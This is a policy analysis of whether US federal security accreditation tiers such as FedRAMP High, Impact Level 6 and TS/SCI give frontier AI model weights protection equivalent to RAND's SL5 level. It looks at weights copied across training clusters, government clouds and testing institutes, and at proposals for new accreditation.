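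The cases still refute the claim that accreditation reliably protects secrets from states and insiders, because the systems had standing gaps that other attackers could also have used while the systems were in operation. The CIA's network lacked basic monitoring, Teixeira's unit left printing unsupervised at night, and cloud reviewers missed the engineers in China for years. An occasional loss alone would not refute the claim, since even a system that stops 99 attacks out of 100 sometimes fails. Further examples, such as the SolarWinds compromise of several federal agencies, make it harder to dismiss the cases as isolated bad luck.

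These cases don't show that every accredited system has such gaps, or that a well-run one would fail to stop most top-priority operations. RAND's definition of SL5 allows some operations to succeed, so a single theft couldn't rule out SL5 protection. Many of the systems have changed since the thefts, and the 2008 infection may reveal little about a network that now blocks unknown drives. But the CIA theft came three years after Snowden's leaks, and Teixeira's leaks came a decade after Snowden's, so new rules alone did not solve the problem.

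Deliberate tests could show how often attacks succeed, because the testers would know how many times they had tried. Suppose a team with the resources of an OC5 attacker ran five independent operations against one system and all five failed. If at least half of such operations succeeded against the system, the chance of five failures would be at most 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, so this result would be fairly good evidence that the system stops most operations of that kind. However, at RAND's upper budget of $1 billion per operation, the five tests could cost $5 billion, and the testers would need methods that only a few states possess.

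## Which copies of a model's weights an authorization covers

A frontier model's weights usually exist in several copies, and a thief needs only one. Each authorization covers one system, so a developer can truthfully say that its model runs in an accredited government cloud while keeping the same weights on computers that no official has examined.

A hypothetical developer has just finished training a model. It keeps the original weights on its training cluster and serves paying customers from a second copy on other machines. A cloud company runs a third copy in a region for federal agencies and a fourth in a region for classified work. The developer gives a fifth copy to a government institute that tests models for dangerous capabilities. The probabilities below are invented.

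| Copy | Who approves the computers | Chance of theft within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | The developer | 20% |
| Commercial service | The developer | 10% |
| FedRAMP High region | FedRAMP, and each agency that uses it | 10% |
| Classified region | Defence or intelligence officials | 2% |
| Testing institute | An official of its own government | 10% |

### Where the boundary runs

An agency might use this model in the FedRAMP High region to summarize safety inspection reports. The agency's authorization covers the summarizing tool, the stored reports and the staff who maintain them. The weights are on the cloud company's servers, inside a different authorization boundary, and the agency relies on the company's FedRAMP evidence for that part. Neither boundary includes the training cluster, although the weights came from there and the next version will too. If a spy copies the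 weights from the cluster, both authorizations remain valid, and every control the assessors tested may still be working.

The government approvals also exist mainly to protect the government's information. An agency rates the harm it would suffer if its inspection reports leaked, and the secrecy of a company's weights may play no part in that rating. For example, in *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced that all three groups of models had FedRAMP High approval on Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models. Anyone can download the weights of GPT OSS and Nemotron, so the approval can't depend on keeping weights secret.

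The same servers may also hold secret weights, and controls such as SC-7(10) would help protect those weights. But a developer can't infer from the approval that an assessor considered how a state would steal a model.

### The chance of losing at least one copy

If the five thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is one minus the chance that all five stay safe:

1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.9) = 0.428, or 42.8 percent

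The total risk is more than twice the risk to the worst-protected copy. Making the classified copy perfectly secure would lower the total only to 41.7 percent, because that copy adds so little risk. Other changes would lower the total much more.

| Change | Chance that a thief gets at least one copy |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8% |
| The classified copy becomes perfectly secure | 41.7% |
| The institute tests through an interface and holds no copy | 36.5% |
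| The training cluster's risk falls from 20% to 10% | 35.7% |
| The training cluster becomes perfectly secure | 28.6% |
| All five copies reach the classified copy's 2% | 9.6% |

Even if every copy were protected as well as the classified one, the total risk would be nearly five times the risk to a single copy. Making fewer copies may therefore be cheaper than protecting each one better.

Real thefts would probably not be independent. The copies may run on the same software and the same kind of chip, so one unpublished flaw could expose several at once. If a thief could take the other copies only when it also took the one in the training cluster, the total risk would be 20 percent. If no two thefts happened in the same year, it would be 52 percent, the sum of the five individual risks. Perfect security for the classified copy would not change the total in the first case and would lower it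 by two percentage points in the second, so this conclusion holds in both cases.

A state that finds the classified region too difficult to breach can move its best people to the training cluster, which might raise the risk there above 20 percent. RAND's SL5 benchmark avoids this problem by restricting where any copy of the weights may be. A federal authorization doesn't restrict copies outside its own boundary.

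The copies may also differ in value. A training cluster can hold unreleased models and the files needed to continue training them, while a classified region may hold an older model or one adapted for government work. A thief would then have another reason to prefer the cluster.

### Frontier models in government clouds

Microsoft offers OpenAI's models at every tier from FedRAMP High to Top Secret. According to Microsoft (2025), its Azure OpenAI service was approved for FedRAMP High in September 2024, and for IL6 and Top Secret work under ICD 503 in early 2025. In January 2026, Microsoft added GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, to its Secret and Top Secret clouds (*Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret*, 2026). By September, it had added three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, to Azure Government (*Advancing trusted AI innovation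 with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models*, 2026).

A model's availability in a government cloud doesn't always mean it is approved at that cloud's highest security tier. In its government cloud newsletter for late June, AWS (2026) listed FedRAMP High authorization for some models separately from the availability of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On September 1, AWS (2026) made Claude Fable 5.1, a more advanced Anthropic model, available in GovCloud, its region for US government work. AWS didn't give a FedRAMP level in the announcement. A buyer who needs High approval would have to check the model as well as the region.

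Anthropic has announced FedRAMP High approval for Claude models on Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reports that agencies can also use GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's own business product, ChatGPT Enterprise, which has a FedRAMP authorization. That authorization alone doesn't mean the model is authorized at the High level.

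It is less certain where Anthropic's models stand in classified work. The company built versions called Claude Gov, which a person familiar with them said could operate in Top Secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). AWS also offers Bedrock in its Top Secret cloud. But Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* (June 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later moved to remove Anthropic from all military workflows after a dispute over usage rules, while the NSA and other parts of the government kept working with the company. When an agency stops using a model, someone still has to delete the copy, and outsiders have little chance of verifying the deletion.

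### The weights are on the cloud company's side

An agency that uses one of these models doesn't normally receive the weights. According to AWS, for example, an agency uses Claude Opus 4.8 by sending requests to an API in GovCloud. The agency's programmers couldn't copy the weights from their own computers, though they could leak every document they sent to the model.

According to AWS's documentation, the Bedrock team owns and runs a separate account for each developer in each region. After a developer delivers its model to AWS, AWS copies the developer's "inference and training software" into that account, to which the developer has no access. This description mentions software and not weights, though AWS could hardly run the model without them.

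The weights are therefore very probably inside AWS's boundary, where neither the agency nor the developer can reach them. This improves security because a spy on the developer's staff can't log in to the government copy. For newer models, AWS also advertises an engine with "zero operator access", meaning that its own staff can't get in either. If that works as advertised, it would address one of the main insider threats. Neither protection helps if a spy on the developer's staff copies the weights before delivery.

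One government region in the table may also represent several copies. Agencies must call Opus 4.8 through a profile that can send requests to more than one region, which suggests that AWS runs the model in more than one. If two regions each had an independent 10 percent risk of losing a copy, the chance of losing at least one would be 19 percent.

Federal policy could further increase the number of copies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump in June, tells national security agencies to prevent any company from disabling a model they depend on, or materially changing it without the government's approval. Agencies can meet that aim more easily with a copy in a government cloud than with an interface to the developer's own servers. The memorandum also orders agencies to start model exchanges "accessible across multiple enclaves"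 and to obtain the most advanced models faster. These orders are sensible for a military that must not lose its tools in a crisis, but they could put newer weights in more places.

### What protects the developer's own copy

No government official approves the training cluster in the example, so its protection depends mainly on the developer. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will manage severe risks from their models. A typical framework consists of if-then commitments. If a model gains a certain dangerous capability, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon, the company must put certain safeguards in place, including protection against theft, before it continues.

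Which attackers the framework includes matters a great deal when comparing it with SL5. A company that promises to stop criminal groups could lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service without breaking its promise. If the promise also leaves out employees whom a state has recruited, it excludes one of the most likely routes for an OC5 operation. A company may have good reason to limit its promise this way, since RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. But the company has to state the limit explicitly for readers to know what the promise covers.

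Many commitments are too vague for that, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

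These scores measure what companies' policies promise, and a company could protect its weights better or worse than that. The criteria also cover much more than theft, so a low total doesn't prove that security is weak. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later revisions without clear justification. A federal agency that weakens its protection through tailoring must at least record why.

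Most frontier developers are only just reaching SL3, according to an informal estimate in the FAR.AI talk. If that is right, the copy of a model's weights on the training cluster may be about two levels below SL5, even when another copy is stored in a Top Secret cloud.

### Federal rules for the training cluster

No federal law in force in late 2026 appears to set a general security standard for a developer's own weights. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, as a lawyer explained in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Several frontier AI bills were still pending in Congress at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

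The June memorandum instead directs the Defense Department, the NSA and others to help developers by forming partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, or by about October. These may include sharing intelligence on threats, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, better physical security for data centres and help with vetting staff. The help with vetting could address a serious weakness in the SL5 draft standard, under which private investigators vet staff without access to intelligence files. A developer that accepted all this help might be much harder to steal from, but its cluster still wouldn't have an authorization.

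The memorandum separately orders baseline AI security practices for the "national security enterprise", which it defines as the Defense Department, the intelligence community and other agencies with national security roles. That definition doesn't include a private company's training cluster.

The government may have used export controls in one case. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small trade news site, reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described a "chaotic federal ban" that month on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, which may have been the same measure. It is unclear whether any such restriction remained in force at the end of the year. An export licence controls whom a company may knowingly give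 its model to, but doesn't specify how the company should protect the model from theft.

Some U.S. states have gone further. California requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for breaking their own commitments, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Nee writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that, starting January 1, 2027, an Illinois law will require safeguards specifically against the theft of model weights. Such duties apply to the developer's own copy, which the federal tiers generally don't cover, but a legal duty to have safeguards doesn't guarantee that they would stop a nation-state attacker.

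### Copies for government testers

A testing institute adds a fifth copy only if the developer gives it the weights, which makes the institute's computers another target. If testers use the model through an interface while the developer keeps the weights, there is no new copy to steal.

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could measure the models' capabilities.

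This doesn't settle whether CAISI holds weights, because a developer can switch off its filters for one customer's account while keeping the model on its own servers. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which an ordinary internet connection couldn't reach. For such a test, the developer might hand over weights, or the testers might use a copy that a cloud company already runs in a classified region. NIST did not specify the method or the tier of the computers.

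Even when testers use a model only through an interface, someone who steals a tester's password can use the model, possibly without its safeguards, until the developer closes the account. The thief could also train another model on its answers, which is known as distillation. Both could do serious damage, but neither gives the thief the weights, and the developer can watch for unusual use and cut it off.

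Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the NSA a larger role in this work. The NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

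The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" protections, including for cybersecurity and insider risk. This at least allows for the possibility that the government could lose a company's model. But the order doesn't name a tier or an attacker, and it mentions only access, not weights. The details may be in the testing framework that officials finalized in August. They had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and it was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) discussed what it left unclear.

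The 30-day limit could matter if officials receive weights. At a constant rate, a 10 percent annual chance of theft is about 0.9 percent over 30 days. If the institute in the example deleted its copy after that time, the total risk would fall from 42.8 to 37.0 percent, almost as low as if it had never held one. This assumes that the institute deletes every backup and that attackers don't concentrate on the weeks before a release, when the model is most valuable to them.

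*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wants access to "all" models, without naming the companies taking part. If the agency stored weights on its Top Secret networks, they would have stronger formal protection than on most company servers. But Snowden took his documents from networks at that level, and an agency holding every developer's newest model would be a very attractive target.

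The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on November 10, would make NSA reviews compulsory by requiring developers to give the agency access to covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill was still in committee that month.

Outsiders may learn less about these arrangements from now on. In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Analysts in the article doubted that security agencies would share findings as openly as CAISI, a civilian body, had.

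A copy at Britain's AI Security Institute would need a separate assessment, since FISMA wouldn't ordinarily apply to a British government computer. The rule that US intelligence agencies must accept British authorizations doesn't cover a company's commercial weights either. One open question Conner lists is whether the unpublished American framework lets developers share covered models with foreign governments at all.

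## Whether any tier corresponds to SL5

Even a developer that kept every copy of its weights in accredited systems could not count on SL5 protection, because no existing tier, as written, provides it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A tier corresponds to SL5 only if meeting its requirements gives good reason to expect most top-priority operations by the most capable states to fail.
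2. FISMA High and FedRAMP High start from the harm a breach would do and name no such attacker, so meeting them doesn't give that reason.
3. Impact Level 6 and the TS/SCI rules address foreign intelligence services, but nobody wrote them for model weights in constant use on thousands of accelerators, so meeting them doesn't give enough reason either.
4. No existing tier, as written, therefore corresponds to SL5.

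A system may be much stronger than its tier requires, and its owner may have excellent reasons to trust it. But those reasons would come from that system's own design and tests, so they might not apply to other systems in the same tier.

### Testing the premises

In the first premise, "correspond" means to match in results. Matching in controls or intended adversaries would be a different standard, so the table covers all three.

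| Tier | Controls | Adversary | Reason to expect a state to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISMA High | Lacks two-person approval and one-way links, among others | Harm sets the level, and NIST leaves APTs to extra controls | Little, since NIST says extra controls are likely needed |
| FedRAMP High | Adds exfiltration controls but no cap on output | No class of attacker | Little, since the required test is far smaller than a state operation |
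| Impact Level 6 | No cap on output in the public baselines | States and insiders, with no stated budget or skill | Some, though CNSS intends its baselines as minimal protection |
| TS/SCI | Only one part of RAND's SL5 benchmark | Foreign intelligence services, with no budget or skill stated in the public rules | Some, though insiders have removed large amounts of material |

Every tier's controls fall short of SL5. The classified tiers come close to SL5 in the adversaries they are meant to stop, and these are arguably the same. But the public rules don't specify whether a system must withstand those adversaries' top-priority operations or only their routine ones.

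The best argument for the unclassified tiers is that an agency can add controls, such as two-person approval, chip-level protection and a cap on output. Its system could then come close to the SL5 draft standard, but that protection would come from the agency's own choices rather than from the High baseline.

The third premise depends on how people use weights. A Top Secret report can stay encrypted until an analyst opens it, but the weights of a busy model sit unencrypted in the chips' memory day and night while engineers change the software around them. If 2 percent of a cluster's 10,000 accelerators failed each year, technicians would replace about four a week, and each replacement would bring a person and a new part close to the weights.

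Current commercial accelerators fall short of SL5's requirements, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host's processor for memory isolation, and manufacturers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. The draft also suggests that SL5 may call for an updated ICD 705, with extra rules for AI data centres.

The number of chips alone doesn't put weights beyond the classified rules, though. El Capitan, a supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses for classified nuclear weapons work, has more than 40,000 accelerators, so the government can evidently authorize a cluster of that size. But the officials who authorized it accepted the risk for weapons simulations by cleared staff, which doesn't show that the chips would keep a model's weights from a compromised host. The premise is therefore stronger as a claim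 about how AI companies work than about scale.

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, argued in *Security* that government clearances take too long for the AI industry, that strict compartments would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Many technical staff are also not US citizens. These are reasons companies might refuse to adopt the classified rules, but they don't show that the rules would fail to stop a spy if adopted.

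### TS/SCI in RAND's own benchmark

RAND lists TS/SCI protection at SL5. The government specialists it interviewed had probably seen such systems firsthand. If RAND had thought this protection was weak against top-priority operations, it could have listed TS/SCI at SL4, beside FedRAMP High.

But by RAND's assessment, TS/SCI protection is not sufficient for SL5, even if it is necessary. TS/SCI systems had existed for decades by 2024, when RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or security plan can "both fully utilize and defend" frontier AI against the highest-priority operations of capable states.

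This reply is weaker for an isolated model, because the main difficulty RAND identified in 2024 was serving customers outside the protected network. Nevo's word "fully" also allows for a facility that protects a model but makes little use of it.

### Protection that outsiders can't see

The US government has guarded nuclear secrets for about 80 years, and it may protect some special access programmes or nuclear command systems well enough to stop most top-priority operations. It also has tools that companies lack, including some anti-tamper technology that Nevo notes it has declined to share because of its sensitivity. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that some government system reaches SL5.

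Even if a secret programme has achieved SL5, the label "special access" doesn't guarantee that the next programme will. The first programme would show only that the government can build an SL5 system. A developer also can't adopt a secret programme's security rules if it isn't allowed to read them.

Experience with nuclear command might not carry over well either. A nuclear command system has to deliver short, authenticated orders without fail, on specialized equipment. A frontier model runs on commercial chips with software that engineers may change every day, and an owner following SL5 would rather have an outage than have the weights stolen.

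High priority and strict secrecy have also failed to prevent espionage before. The Manhattan Project was one of the most closely guarded projects of its time, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of its plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

### A model kept offline in a SCIF

The existing TS/SCI rules, with a few additions, could plausibly give SL5 protection to a model that is stored but not run. For example, an agency could put the only copy on one encrypted drive, lock the drive in a safe in a SCIF, and split the key between two officials in other buildings. A thief would need the drive and both halves of the key, and most attacks on software, networks and chips would have no target.

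The objection succeeds for an archive, but few people want a frontier model only to store it. To use one, an agency has to decrypt the weights on a machine, maintain that machine and let someone carry the answers out. The extra risk may be small with one offline server and ten cleared analysts, but it could be very large with hundreds of researchers and a new version every few weeks. RAND's August 2026 design for highly secure data centres and the pilot sites that Nevo proposes are both closer to the first case, since they would run finished models and leave out the main training.

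An archive also needs encryption that stays strong. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the NSA said on December 2, 2026, that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. A state that copied the drive today could wait for a way to read it. By then the model might be obsolete, although knowledge of how to make a weapon would stay valuable longer. Because the NSA didn't specify the discoveries, it isn't clear whether they affect encrypted drives.

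### Doubts about security levels as such

Some criticism applies to both RAND's levels and the federal tiers. Documents that define security levels tend to treat security as the enforcement of a policy. If the policy is incomplete, even perfect enforcement leaves a way in, and a capable state can read the public list of requirements and look for what it omits.

Organizations also reinterpret requirements to suit themselves. For example, a company may decide that the isolated network a standard requires would severely hamper its research. It may instead install a closely monitored link, record it as an equivalent measure and claim the level. An assessor who has watched the company spend a year and a lot of money on the other requirements may find it hard to reject the claim.

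A security checklist can go out of date without being edited. If an encryption method fails, for example, every system that relies on it becomes weaker, but the completed checklists stay the same.

If these critics are right that no list can certify resistance to a state, then no tier that consists mainly of a list corresponds to SL5. The same reasoning would count against the SL5 draft standard. Lists would still be useful, because a missing control can show that a system is insecure. RAND doesn't claim more than this for its lists, and it calls its newer scale for algorithmic insights "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

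A realistic attack would be better evidence than a list of controls, but the field doesn't seem to have agreed on how to run one. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues in 2026 ranked the writing of specifications for top-tier red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities, and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance.

A harsher critic would say that nobody can protect a file in constant use from a top-priority operation for even two years, and that the measures needed would leave a company barely able to operate. If so, governments and developers should put more effort into preparing for a theft, for example by hardening the hospitals and power grids that someone could attack with a stolen model. That would be prudent even if SL5 is achievable, since RAND's definition allows for some operations to succeed. Delaying a theft is still worthwhile,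 because a rival gains less from a model it steals two years later.

### Nothing yet to correspond to

A tier can be compared with SL5 even though nobody has publicly shown that an SL5 system exists, because SL5 can serve as a requirement. Similarly, a buyer can ask for a safe that withstands ten hours of drilling before any manufacturer makes one, and can reject the safes on sale if there is no good reason to think they would last that long.

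The vagueness of the SL5 definition is a bigger problem. It requires a system to stop most top-priority operations by states. Suppose three states each mount one such operation against the same weights, and each operation has a 49 percent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of losing the weights is 1 − 0.51³, or about 87 percent. If each operation had a 15 percent chance, the chance of losing the weights would be about 39 percent. Both systems meet the definition, but most owners would tolerate only the second, and perhaps not even that.

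Nobody can measure how far a tier falls short until someone defines "most" as a number. The argument therefore shows only that the tiers give too little reason to expect state operations to fail, not that such an operation would breach every system in them.

### Who would accredit a new tier

Leading developers don't seem to be close to SL5. The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported on December 4, 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged in August that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers. The company maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level.

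Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that two former officials called for a larger government role. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies should "frankly be required to do a lot more". Brianna Rosen, who worked at the National Security Council, said the companies need classified threat assessments and specialized expertise from the government. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the labs' security as its own responsibility, not as a private business decision.

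The main proposals would give the job of approval to different people.

| Proposal | Who would approve a system | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Government-backed sprint to SL5 | Not settled, though the government would own the full-scale sites | Quarterly attacks led by the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA |
| Private standard | The company's own security chief or site security manager | The draft's controls, as the company applies them |
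| Secure data centres for military and intelligence use | Probably the agency's authorizing official | New federal technical standards |
| Rules for defence contractors | The Defense Department, by a method it has to choose | Protection "similar to" that of national security systems |

Nevo wants the White House to coordinate a two-to-three-year sprint. He argues that companies won't do enough alone, because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft and fall behind rivals if they alone spend heavily on security. CAISI and the defence and energy departments would first study whether existing sites could be converted. The government would then build small pilot sites and, if they worked, full-scale centres costing tens of billions of dollars. It would own these centres and run them with private partners, as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories.

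Nevo doesn't name an official who would certify a site, but his test is the most demanding of the four. Under it, government teams would attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion, deception and insiders' credentials, and owners would have to fix critical findings quickly.

A 1,000-person operation lasting three years would take 120 times as much work as an exercise that occupied 100 people for a whole quarter (1,300 person-weeks). The testers could partly make up the difference with tools their agencies already have. But an agency might hesitate to use a valuable zero-day in a test, since the system's owner would then fix the flaw and might tell the manufacturer.

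The SL5 Task Force would let companies act without waiting for the government. Its draft lists OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, as contributors, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft doesn't settle whether government help is necessary, but Thiergart said in her talk that SL5, unlike the levels below it, requires industry and government to work together.

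She also suggested rewarding secure companies with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. Self-approval would then be harder to defend, because one signature by a company's own officer could be worth millions of dollars to the company.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. This goal is closer to RAND's definition of SL5 than any of the tiers are, because it is defined by the attackers the centres must resist. According to Biometric Update's *White House AI Action Plan charts high stakes path to global dominance*, the Defense Department, the intelligence community and CAISI would write the technical standards together. Under normal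 practice, though, an agency's authorizing official could still accept a security gap in a particular centre.

These data centres would protect the government's copies but not the developer's training cluster. A bill in Congress, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, went further by calling for a description of a "hypothetical initiative" to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment, including how to vet staff and protect the weights.

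Congress has already ordered something like a new tier for defence contractors. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence policy law, requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and to make contractors follow it. The framework covers model weights and training data and applies to companies that develop, store or host them for the department. It could therefore apply to a developer's own training cluster, which federal authorizations generally don't cover.

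The strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to" that of national security systems. This standard is imprecise because those systems range from unclassified to Top Secret. The department must also weigh the downsides of slowing AI development, and must build as far as feasible on existing programmes such as CMMC. Because it suspended CMMC's outside assessments in July 2026, it would have to revive them or find another way to check the contractors' work.

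Another part of the same law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), directs the NSA to publish guidance on defending AI from theft by nation-state adversaries, the kind of attacker SL5 addresses. But companies don't have to follow the guidance, and Congress didn't create an approval to go with it.

Nuclear power regulation offers another model. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security standards, with AI developers in mind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells plant owners what kind of attackers they must be able to defeat, and its inspectors evaluate mock attacks on the plants. An AI regulator could likewise specify the attacker, leave the defences to the company and have an outside team test them. But the commission doesn't require private plants to defend against attacks by a foreign government, as an AI company would have to do under SL5.
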